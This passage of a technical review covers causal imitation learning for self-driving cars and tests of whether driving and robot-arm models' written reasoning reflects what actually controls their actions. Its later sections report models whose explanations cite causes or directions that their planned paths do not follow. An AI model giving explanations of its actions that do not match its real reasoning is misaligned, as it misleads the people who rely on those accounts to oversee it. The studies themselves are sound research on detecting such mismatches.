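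Unrecorded confounders add more possible causal graphs. A crossing guard outside the camera's view might wave the pedestrian out and stop the driver, while the oncoming driver copies what he sees. This explanation also fits the log. If it were true, a pedestrian who stepped out without the guard's signal would have no effect on the driver. Recording ten times as many approaches would make the percentages more precise but would not favour any of these graphs over the others.

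Even with only two variables, the joint distribution is not generally enough to tell which one causes the other without further assumptions about the process that produced the data (Richens and Everitt, 2024, *Robust agents learn causal world models*).

### When the driver knows something the recording lacks

A policy that only has to match a driver's performance does not need the whole causal graph. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022, first presented in 2020) that cloning succeeds if the policy receives every direct cause of the expert's action and no unrecorded factor influences both that action and another variable. The policy then only has to take each action as often as the expert does when those causes have the same values.

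Their main example breaks this condition. A drone films a motorway from above and records the speeds and positions of the cars, summarised as Z. The driver of one car also watches the tail light L of the car in front, which the drone cannot see. His action is X, and Y is 1 if he drives well and 0 if not. In the simplest version, every variable is 0 or 1:

$$L := Z \oplus U, \quad X := Z \oplus \neg L, \quad Y := X \oplus Z \oplus L$$

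The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Z and U are independent coin tosses. The driver scores 1 every time. When Z is 0, he accelerates (X = 1) only if the light is off, and when Z is 1, only if it is on.

The drone's data contains Z but not L, and the light is on half the time for either value of Z, so the driver's acceleration looks like a coin toss in the recording. A clone reproduces this behavior perfectly and scores 0.5 on average, as does every other policy that uses only Z. Real drivers don't behave this way. The equations make the loss from one missing input as large as possible.

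Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if some policy that can be computed from the recordings matches it in every causal model with the given graph. To check this, an engineer deletes the arrows that leave X and looks for a set of recorded inputs, **Z**, that makes the action and the outcome independent:

$$(Y \perp X \mid \mathbf{Z}) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$$

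A policy that copies P(x | **z**) matches the expert if such a set exists; otherwise, no policy is guaranteed to match. In the tail-light graph, the path X ← L → Y connects the action to the outcome, and blocking it would require a recording of L. If the light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, the arrow L → Y would disappear and cloning from Z alone would work.

If the check fails, the graph alone cannot guarantee a suitable policy. The probabilities in the data sometimes still identify one, for instance when the recording includes a variable through which the action has its whole effect on the outcome. Zhang and colleagues provide an algorithm that searches for such cases.

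### Why every available input can be too many

In a second motorway example, the recording also shows whether a car on the left brakes (W). That car responds to the same tail light as the driver and to the weather, which is unrecorded and affects the outcome. The driver ignores the car on the left. Here the tail light affects the outcome only through his action, so copying his response to Z is sufficient.

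A clone that receives both Z and W, the left-hand car's braking, does worse than one that receives only Z. W helps to predict the driver's action because both respond to the tail light. But the left-hand car also brakes for bad weather, so a clone that relies on W changes speed with the weather, which the driver never did. On synthetic data based on real motorway recordings, Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each policy's distribution of outcomes and the driver's, where 0 is a perfect match. The distance was 0.0018 for the policy that used only Z and 0.2937 for the one that used both inputs.

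Unlike in the brake-light case, the policy here makes a single decision, so its errors cannot feed back into its inputs. A larger network would not help, because the clone already predicts the driver's recorded actions better with W than without it.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022; first presented in 2021) extends the check to a series of decisions. In one example, a driver reacts to car horns, which a car without a microphone cannot detect. The horn depends only on the vehicles in front, behind and to the side. With cameras in all three directions, a policy can infer when the horn sounds and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, every policy scores 0.5, compared with 1 for the driver.

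In a series of decisions, a later action can also make up for an earlier one. Kumor and colleagues give a graph in which the first action depends on something unrecorded, but the second can use an input that makes the first action irrelevant to the outcome. An engineer who checked the two actions separately would wrongly conclude that imitation is impossible. The extended check finds the right inputs for each action and, like the original, is necessary and sufficient.

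They also generated 10,000 random causal models for each of four graphs. For the graph with the repairable first action, cloning from all available inputs missed the expert's average reward by 0.26%, compared with 0.04% when cloning from the inputs their method chose. This suggests that the wrong inputs usually do little harm in random models. The examples that lose half the reward are deliberately adversarial, so neither test shows how much a real driving policy would lose.

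A bigger obstacle is that the engineer has to supply the graph. Kumor and colleagues call this a fundamental requirement for any agent that operates with hidden variables. As the crossing example shows, it may not be possible to infer the graph from recordings, so the arrows have to come from people's knowledge of traffic. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) studies the same question when some variables are independent only in certain contexts. For example, a tail light might matter only when the car in front is close.

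### The case for blaming feedback

Spencer and colleagues, who attribute most so-called causal confusion to feedback, classify imitation problems by what it takes to cure them. They call the three classes regimes:

- In the easy regime, the type of policy being trained is flexible enough to reproduce the expert exactly. More data and a larger network are sufficient.
- In the hard regime, it is not flexible enough, and the expert never enters some of the situations that the policy will reach. The recordings contain no correct answer for those situations, so someone has to ask the expert. DAgger does this by running the policy and collecting the expert's answers wherever it goes.
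- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the policy is again not flexible enough, but the expert enters every situation the policy will reach, if only rarely. A simulator can then replace the expert.

For the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE. The simplest version runs the policy in a simulator to find how often each situation s occurs, then trains again with each recorded example weighted by

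$$w(s) = \frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

where ρ is the frequency of the situation under the policy or the expert. If the weights are accurate, the expected number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the run, not to its square.

In the 1,000-frame brake-light recording, only 10 frames have a pedestrian ahead and the light off. The light rule never brakes in closed loop, so under it all 100 frames with a pedestrian would have the light off. ALICE would give each of those 10 recorded frames a weight of 10, and every frame with the light on a weight of 0. This raises the light rule's error from 2% to 10% and leaves the pedestrian rule's at 3%, so training would now favour the pedestrian rule. Nobody has to draw a causal graph or suspect the light, but the recording must contain some frames with a pedestrian and the light off. Without them there would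 be nothing to reweight, and only an expert could supply the answer.

To find out which regime common test tasks belong to, Spencer and colleagues trained policies to imitate 25 expert runs per task, with and without the previous action as an extra input. The table gives average rewards for four of the simulated tasks (higher is better).

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
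| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

In MountainCar, one of the tasks de Haan and colleagues used to demonstrate causal confusion, including the previous action did no harm. Spencer and colleagues report that other published failures of cloning largely disappeared with better optimisation and different networks. Those changes would not have fixed failures due to a hidden cause, so this is good evidence for their diagnosis in these tasks. The falls in Walker2d and Ant are harder to interpret because the results varied widely from run to run.

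The evidence does not cover policies that steer by camera, because these tasks give the policy the full state of the machine and Spencer and colleagues ran no experiments with partial observations. They also report that the tasks were so easy for cloning that ALICE had no room to improve on it.

### Wind as a hidden cause

Sanjiban Choudhury and Andrew Bagnell, who co-wrote the feedback paper, also studied a case in which a hidden cause does cause the clone's error. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) consider a pilot demonstrating straight flight on a windy day. A lasting gust pushes the drone left and also makes its next recorded turn go further left than the pilot intended. A clone trained on these recordings can learn to turn left whenever it is already on the left.

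A simple version shows the size of the error. Let X be the drone's offset from its course and Y the recorded turn. The pilot intends to correct half the offset, so the right rule is a slope of −0.5. The offset is the sum of Z, the part left over from a moment earlier, and a gust U, which also adds to the turn:

$$X = Z + U, \qquad Y = -0.5X + U$$

If Z and U are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, cloning fits the slope

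$$\frac{E[XY]}{E[X^2]} = \frac{-0.5 \times 2 + 1}{2} = 0$$

The clone doesn't correct its course at all. If the gusts have twice the variance, the slope becomes +1/6 and the clone steers further off course. Both results assume unlimited data and the right type of policy, so the problem would not fall into the easy regime even though a straight line describes the pilot's rule exactly.

The remedy comes from economics. An instrument is a quantity that affects X, is independent of the hidden cause, and affects Y only through X. Z meets all three conditions, because the earlier position cannot depend on a gust that had not yet arrived. Comparing how Y and X vary with Z recovers the pilot's rule:

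$$\frac{E[ZY]}{E[ZX]} = \frac{-0.5}{1} = -0.5$$

Swamy and colleagues developed two versions for neural networks. DoubIL uses a simulator to redraw each state with a fresh gust, so the gust is no longer linked to the recorded action. ResiduIL needs only the recordings, and trains the policy against a second network trained to predict the policy's errors from the earlier state. In simulated tasks with a lunar lander and two walking robots, both methods came closer to the expert's intended actions than cloning did.

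If the wind persists, the method has to use states from further back as instruments, and these are weaker because they predict the present state less well. The method also assumes that the disturbance is simply added to the action. Even when it approximately recovers the pilot's rule, its guarantee still allows the loss to grow with the square of the run's length, so the method does not solve the feedback problem.

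An engineer can test for hidden causes by comparing the cloned policy with the instrument-based one. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the two policies' actions in a given state differ by the average hidden disturbance in that state. If the policies still disagree when data is plentiful, a hidden cause is probably present. If they agree but the policy fails in closed loop, feedback or an inflexible network is a better explanation. The engineer can also record the suspected cause, such as the tail light, and train the same network again.

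A policy can have both problems. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, report that an earlier method of cloning from causally chosen inputs compounds errors in long control tasks, and that choosing the inputs becomes impractical with many variables. They combine causal choice of inputs with two methods that infer the expert's goals. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* addresses the tail-light and wind problems together, using the history of each run as an instrument. Its algorithm outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks.

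### What good performance implies about a policy

An agent might also acquire causal knowledge as a by-product of performing well. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings if its regret stays low under a large enough set of distribution shifts. Regret is how far an agent's average reward falls below the best it could have earned. The theorem applies to any architecture, unlike the proof for liquid networks, which concerned only the network's own equations.

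The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a self-driving car loses 1 point for a needless stop and 9 points for hitting a pedestrian, so it should brake if the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 10%. An investigator wants to know r, the probability that a pedestrian steps out if the investigator makes an oncoming car slow down. She tells the self-driving car that she will slow the oncoming car with probability q and will otherwise keep pedestrians off the road. The chance of a pedestrian is then q × r. If an optimal self-driving car starts to brake when q reaches 0.2, r must be 50%. If it starts when q reaches 0.125, r must be 80%. By finding many such switching points, the investigator could recover the graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the reward.

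The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must perform well under interventions on every variable in its environment, and it receives information about which intervention occurred. Its own action must not change the parts of the environment that determine its reward, but a car's braking affects what pedestrians do next. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this last restriction. If the agent is good but not optimal, the recovered probabilities are approximate and weak causal links may be missing.

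The theorem implies that if recordings cannot distinguish between two causal graphs, no training method can guarantee a policy that does well under all the shifts on which the graphs disagree. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting to new conditions. For example, a car could not learn from the crossing log alone whether to predict more pedestrians when an oncoming car slows.

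The theorem also does not make the policy legible. Richens and Everitt say that an interpretable causal model can always be extracted from a sufficiently capable and robust controller, but their procedure does this by observing the policy's choices under a great many interventions. It gives no way to find the model in the weights, so the network itself can remain unreadable. Their demonstration used random environments with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. To apply the procedure to a car, someone would first have to list the variables in traffic and find a way to set each of them.

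Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The agent receives goals that consist of up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition from one state to the next, with an error of at most

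$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An algorithm extracts the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between two goals and recording which one it pursues. With n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error is at most 0.0067, almost seven times the probability. The agent may therefore have learned nothing about a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van.

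The proof assumes that the environment is finite, that its rules do not change, and that the agent observes all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as every car does. Richens and colleagues also show that nothing useful can be extracted from an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes. If a lane-keeping policy accepts no goals, the algorithm has no choices to analyze, so the theorem does not imply that the policy contains a world model.

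### Interventions that could identify the causes

Recordings can fit more than one causal graph, so engineers have to intervene to tell which is right. In a simulator, they can set any variable they have modelled and see whether the policy's action changes. They can also find the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, as ALICE requires. But they cannot learn from a simulator why a recorded driver braked, and simulated traffic responds only to the causes its programmers built in. If simulated pedestrians ignore oncoming cars, for example, engineers cannot learn from the simulator that real pedestrians respond to them.

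Driving the policy in closed loop on a real road tests it against the true causes. The mask search by de Haan and colleagues used rewards from closed-loop runs this way, but only in simulation. A poor result shows that the policy relies on something wrong, but identifying the mistake requires runs with different inputs. On a public road, each of those runs could injure someone, and a shortcut that works everywhere the car has driven would go undetected.

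Expert queries give the most direct evidence about the demonstrator. An engineer could show a driver the same scene with the dashboard light edited on and off, and ask what he would do. This measures his response under do(light = on), which the recording does not contain. Spencer and colleagues note that such queries are impractical in many settings because people must give rapid control commands without feeling their effect. A driver who answers from camera images also cannot hear the horn, so his answers show how to act on the policy's information, not necessarily what he responded to on the road.

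To test whether a real vehicle's policy can learn the right causes from recordings, engineers would have to separate causes that normally occur together. On a test track, they could independently move a dummy pedestrian, switch a lead car's tail light and control the dashboard light. They would test human drivers and a policy trained only on recordings with the same combinations, including some absent from the training data. If the same variables changed the braking of both by similar amounts, recordings would have been sufficient for learning those causes. Recordings would have been insufficient if the policy matched the drivers only after further training with simulator runs or expert queries.

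A few runs would not be enough. If the car braked for the dummy in all of 300 independent trials with the dashboard light off, the engineers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 1% of pedestrians under those conditions. They would need more trials at night, in rain and with child-sized dummies, and more to test any other cause they had reason to suspect.

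## Does the explanation match what the policy computes?

A car that has learned to brake for pedestrians can still give a wrong explanation of its braking. Its text might cite a traffic light, or a saliency map might highlight the kerb, because the computation that produces the explanation may not be the one that controls the car. Comparing the explanation with the action can't show whether the explanation is correct, since both may follow from the same scene. To test it, researchers have to change part of the system or its input and see what else changes.

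*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves a policy's decisions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy arrives at them. NVIDIA's lower path errors with a chain of causation are evidence that the text is functional, but not that it is faithful.

### Editing the text and editing the scene

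Suppose a self-driving car's model generates the explanation "slowing for a pedestrian", and the car slows. An experimenter can replace that explanation with "the road is clear". If the car still slows, the slowing did not depend on the text. The experimenter can also erase the pedestrian from the camera images and have the model generate a new explanation and plan. If the new explanation no longer mentions a pedestrian but the car still slows, something else was causing it to slow.

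Editing the text can show whether the stated decision affects the path, but not whether the stated cause is correct. If an edit changes "slowing for the pedestrian" to "slowing for the car ahead", even a perfectly faithful system should still slow as before, because the decision is the same. Only editing the scene can show whether the system is slowing for the pedestrian or for the car ahead.

In October 2026, a team at KAIST, a technical university in South Korea, reported both kinds of test on four driving VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. For the text edits, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had each model write its own reasoning, altered it, and fed it back with the same images, motion history and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

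- deleting the text
- replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length
- inserting the decision from another scene
- having a language model rewrite the decision, for example from a nudge left to a nudge right
- negating the decision with a fixed template, so that a stop for a pedestrian becomes a statement that the path is clear

A network may react to any change of wording, whatever it means. Manalu and colleagues therefore also fed back a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

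$$\Delta_T(s) = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path the model plans from its own text in scene s, $a_T$ is the path it plans after edit T to that text, and D is the average distance between corresponding points of two paths. If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 0.9 metres and paraphrasing the text moves it by 0.3 metres, the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres.

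They blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table gives each edit's average effect as a percentage of that distance. The scenes came from two datasets, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

| Model and dataset | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Reversed | Negated | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0 | 16.6 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.7 | 2.37 m |
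| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 4.4 | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9 | 17.1 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 14.9 | 3.1 | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 18.3 | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION respond mostly to whether any text is present. Giving ORION text with the opposite decision changed its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 is the only model that responds to all three changes of meaning, yet deleting its text makes almost no difference. This may be because text that agrees with the images adds nothing to them, so removing it leaves the path unchanged, while text that contradicts the images can still change the path. Testing only deletion would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that Alpamayo-1.5's text has no effect on its path.

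Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect of a change in meaning is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. But it is hard to say how large the effect should be, because that depends on what the text changes. Alpamayo's path covers 6.4 seconds. If the text changes from keeping speed to braking gently at 1 m/s², a car that fully followed it would finish 20 metres further back, and its path would differ by about 7 metres on average, twice the effect of blanking the cameras. If the text changes from a half-metre nudge left to a half-metre nudge right, fully following it would move the path by a metre at most. The average for Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.64 metres, which would mean the car followed the text almost completely if the change was a nudge, but that the text had almost no effect if the change was braking. Distance also has no direction, so it doesn't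 show whether the path moved the way the new text describes.

### Does the car go to the side it names?

Manalu and colleagues also used the models' unedited outputs to check whether, when the text specified left or right, the planned path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes from DriveLM and 66 of 74 from PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about the rate expected by chance. ORION's text specified a side too rarely for a comparison.

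AutoVLA's text therefore predicts the car's path very well, even though most changes to the text's content barely alter the path. A text can predict an action without causing it. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and that instruction, or the shape of the road in the images, could be a confounder that determines both the text and the path. The two would then agree even if neither affected the other.

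The Alpamayo result is harder to interpret, because bends in the road could account for some of it. At 10 metres per second, a 6.4-second path is 64 metres long. On a right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, the lane shifts about 4.1 metres to the right over that distance. If the explanation correctly describes a half-metre nudge to the left, the car still ends 3.6 metres to the right of its initial heading, and the test counts this as a contradiction. The test can also misjudge a car that steers round a parked truck and returns to its lane, because the endpoint no longer shows which way the car went. Manalu and colleagues report no correction for either problem.

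These errors push the agreement rate towards 50%. They also scatter the endpoints, which could hide a real difference of a metre between the "left" and "right" groups. The medians of the two groups were 0.01 metres apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA on DriveLM. The larger gap suggests turns at junctions, where a gentle bend can't reverse the result. The models' results may therefore differ partly because "left" and "right" refer to turns for AutoVLA and to nudges for Alpamayo-1.5.

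An experimenter can remove the effect of the road by comparing two paths in the same scene. The bend is the same for both paths, so if changing "left" to "right" in the text shifts the path to the right, the bend can't explain the shift. The text edits already supply such pairs, but Manalu and colleagues report how far apart the paths are, not which way they moved. Until someone calculates the direction, 71 out of 155 is a reason to suspect false explanations, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

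### Removing the object that the text names

The scene edits show that bends can't explain every mismatch. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that each model's text gave as the reason for its action, along with the object's shadow and reflections, from every camera view. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. They discarded scenes where the edit left traces, such as the red glare of an erased car's tail lights.

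None of the new texts cited the missing object, so to that extent the explanations do respond to what is in the scene. But the planned paths did not always change when the explanations did. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text first gave a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the object gone, the text gave a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet the planned path was roughly the same as before. The road was the same both times, so its curvature can't account for the mismatch. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the pairs by eye but don't report how often this happened.

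The test also can't identify causes that the text omits, because it removes only what the text names. If a car slows because of the brake lights ahead but the text names a pedestrian as the cause, erasing the pedestrian will expose the error as long as the car still slows, but it won't identify the brake lights. If the text names one real cause and omits another, the test won't reveal the omission.

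### Knowing what matters in traffic

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ask whether driving models know which things in a scene matter. The benchmark, from September 2026, uses 850 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore and sorts the visible objects by what would happen if they changed:

- An active object affects the car now. Had it been absent for the past two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would be different.
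- A dormant object has no effect now but could acquire one through a single physically possible change within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb who steps out.
- A distractor is visible but does neither, like a van parked well away from the car's route.

A language model drafted the graph for each scene, and people reviewed it. They corrected 46% of the graphs, mostly by relabeling a supposed cause as a distractor. The graphs were used to generate 7,285 questions, most of them yes-or-no. In an independent check of 365 questions, the reviewers disagreed with three of the official answers.

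Cosmos-Reason-2, a general model from the family on which NVIDIA builds Alpamayo, did best of the 13 models, with 70.6% of its answers correct against 45.8% for random guessing. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, below chance. It scored 46.4% on active objects, 32.7% on distractors and 30.7% on dormant objects. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training reward for agreement between text and path, which may discourage any reasoning that doesn't lead to a typical manoeuvre, but they present this as a hypothesis, not a controlled result. The test format may also have lowered its score, since answers that a program can't read are marked wrong.

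Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1, so models that answered more causal questions correctly drove barely more accurately. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, which is consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Even a correlation of exactly zero would be weak evidence about faithfulness, because a model could answer the causal questions badly and still report accurately that it brakes for parked vans.

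Chembu and colleagues also described a change to the scene in words, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and asked each model for a new path without changing the images. They compared the results with 1,000 reference paths. ORION gave essentially the same path as before in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 34.0%. WiseAD, the most responsive model, changed its path in the right direction in 48.7% of cases. A poor result is again ambiguous, because the makers may want a driving model to rely on its cameras rather than on a description of a hypothetical pedestrian.

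### One scene in which the text did nothing

One experiment in *CausalDriveBench* seems to contradict the KAIST study. Chembu and colleagues took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five alternatives, which called for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. The model planned the same path every time, even when the researchers hid the images and the car's past motion, leaving the text as the only description of the scene. They conclude that the model's path never draws on its reasoning. A second driving model, OpenREAD, responded to the text only after they hid the images.

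KAIST's edits moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by about half a metre or more on average, so the conclusion is wrong as a general claim. The two results are compatible if the text matters in only some scenes, since an average over 349 scenes can be well above zero even when many of them show no effect. At an open junction with a green light, the images may leave no doubt about what to do.

The researchers may also have tested different routes from text to path. Manalu and colleagues put the edited sentence where the model normally writes its chain of causation, then let its action expert, the part trained to plan paths, work from it. Chembu and colleagues don't say how they inserted the replacement reasoning in the one-scene experiment, though elsewhere in *CausalDriveBench* the prompts ask Alpamayo-1.5 to write coordinates as text. If the replacement reasoning never reached the part of the model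 that produced the path, it could not have changed the path. That would help explain why the path didn't respond even when everything else was hidden.

The studies do agree that deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly affects its path. The KAIST figures are the better evidence for the effect of changing the text, because they cover hundreds of scenes in the model's own input format and include a control for wording.

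### A robot arm with two conflicting texts

The text can matter much more on a robot arm. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes out its reasoning before each short burst of movement. They renamed the objects in its instruction, in its reasoning or in both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". All ten tasks used the same simulated kitchen scene, so the robot could not identify its task from the images alone. Each condition had 600 runs.

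| Instruction | Reasoning | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The policy's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct reasoning restored | 59.3% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, where the instruction is equally wrong and only the reasoning differs. Restoring the correct reasoning raised success on all ten tasks, by between 10 and 87 percentage points, so the arm's movements depend partly on what the reasoning text says. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. It fell 38 points short, and they report the prediction as falsified.

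The inserted text was formatted slightly differently from text the policy writes itself, and nobody measured how that affects success. The difference could change the size of the improvement but is very unlikely to reverse it, because the format carries no information about the task.

In an earlier round of tests, renaming objects in the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points on these tasks but by only 3.2 to 6.2 on three other sets, in which the scene or a fixed type of goal largely determines the action. This may be why the effects in driving are modest. A driving model that can see lane markings, a red light and a queue of cars has little to learn from its own sentence. If so, the text has most influence when the images are ambiguous, and tests on ordinary traffic will underestimate that influence. The influence of the text also varies between models. Trinh and colleagues cite an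 experiment in which another robot policy, GraspVLA, received an instruction and a reasoning text for different tasks. It completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

### Saliency maps and surrogate models

Explanations that are not in words need the same kind of test. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and others tested saliency maps by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputing the maps. A map that shows what the network has learned should change completely. Maps from some methods did change, but those from the popular guided backpropagation method looked much the same even after the randomisation had destroyed most of what the network had learned. Such maps mainly trace the edges in the image, as an untrained edge detector would, so a person who sees the outline of a bird in one can wrongly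 assume that the network detected it too.

A saliency map can pass this check and still not explain the agent's behaviour. In 2020, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen tested claims drawn from saliency maps of game-playing agents. In the Atari game Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the agent used it. When they altered the score in several ways, the agent's play got worse by different amounts but the maps stayed similar, so the maps could not account for the differences. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Similarly, in the drone flights with liquid networks, an LSTM's map could show the target clearly while the drone flew away from it.

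A surrogate model has a different weakness. It can match a policy closely on the data used to fit it and nowhere else. Take the car that brakes whenever its dashboard light is on, and suppose an engineer explains its policy with the surrogate "brakes if a pedestrian is ahead". The surrogate agrees with the policy on 98% of the recorded frames. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on, the policy always brakes and agreement drops to 10%. If the bulb fails, the policy never brakes. Agreement is still 90% because most frames have no pedestrian, but the surrogate is wrong on every frame that has one.

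To reveal the error, the engineer has to run the policy on cases where the light and the pedestrian no longer vary together, and score the surrogate on those cases. More recordings of normal driving would not reveal it. The action influence models and learned graphs described earlier were scored on the agent's ordinary behaviour, so their accuracy is weak evidence of which variables the agent used.

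### Several accounts of one network

Changing a network's activations avoids this problem because the experiment uses the policy itself. But different explanations of the network may predict the same results.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could test that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Or it could test for the first input without the second and for the second without the first, and output true if either test succeeds.

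Researchers test whether a network uses a particular algorithm by running the network on one input, copying the activations thought to hold an intermediate result, and inserting them into a run on another input. If the output changes as it would under that algorithm, the algorithm passes. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on the network, and both passed perfectly, each at several different places. They also found many different parts of the network that could each reproduce its whole behaviour alone. The experiments were flawless by the usual standards, but they left more than one possible explanation.

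*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces a range of failures in the field to this cause. It reports that copying activations between runs separates rival accounts better than switching components off, but that when a network has several routes to the same output, nobody knows beforehand which experiment will tell them apart. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims and to test at least one. It also cites a related problem, which is that an experimenter can change a network's behaviour by altering activations along a direction that the behaviour doesn't normally depend on.

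Joshi and colleagues compare competing explanations of a policy to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. On this view, an experiment on activations narrows the possible explanations to those it can't distinguish, and an honest report would list the ones that remain.

Grant and colleagues' results from robot experiments with the π0.5 policy fit both a policy that memorises positions and one that locates the object and then converts its position into coordinates. An engineer would repair the two differently. Overwriting earlier layers, where an object's identity might still be separate from its position, could help show which kind of policy π0.5 is.

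### What the defenders reply

Some defenders accept the criticism and treat it as a training problem. Foutter and colleagues, one of whom works at NVIDIA, compared Alpamayo on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The planned paths often improved while the text stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a critic, a network that checks whether each step of the reasoning fits the one before it, and used its scores as a reward. The resulting policy scored 4% higher on their measure of faithfulness than one rewarded only for agreement between text and path, and 18% higher than one rewarded only for accurate paths. On artificially altered scenes, it responded 1.6 times as much as an existing policy.

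A faithful policy must produce consistent texts, but a policy that computes its path in some other way can produce them too, so consistency does not prove faithfulness. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking at run time that a robot's actions match its written plan, and this check has the same limit. It can stop a robot from doing something other than what it announced, but it does not show why the robot chose the plan or the actions.

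The KAIST figures give the defenders some support. Alpamayo-1.5 went through reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 as tested did not, and only Alpamayo-1.5 responds consistently to the meaning of its text. Perhaps the reward for agreement strengthened the link. Manalu and colleagues describe training as the only difference between the two models, but NVIDIA also gave Alpamayo-1.5 a newer backbone, which may explain the result instead.

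A more pragmatic reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. For activations, Méloux and colleagues mention the option of accepting either of two accounts if both predict what a network will do and how to change it. On ordinary roads, AutoVLA's text would predict the path, but it wouldn't show how to change it, since rewriting the text barely changes the path. If the text predicts the path only because the two share a cause, the prediction is reliable only while that cause affects both.

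### A test that both sides could accept

Foutter and colleagues define a faithful text strictly. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the old decision through another channel. Taken literally, their equation means the path can depend only on the final words. No car could drive that way, because "turn right" doesn't specify where the kerb is. A workable version would let the images supply the geometry and require only that the decision go through the text.

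Even that version has an uncomfortable consequence, which appears when the experimenter edits text and scene separately. Suppose a model brakes as follows, in metres per second squared (the figures are invented):

| | Text cites a pedestrian | Text calls the road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the images | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Pedestrian erased | 0.5 | 0 |

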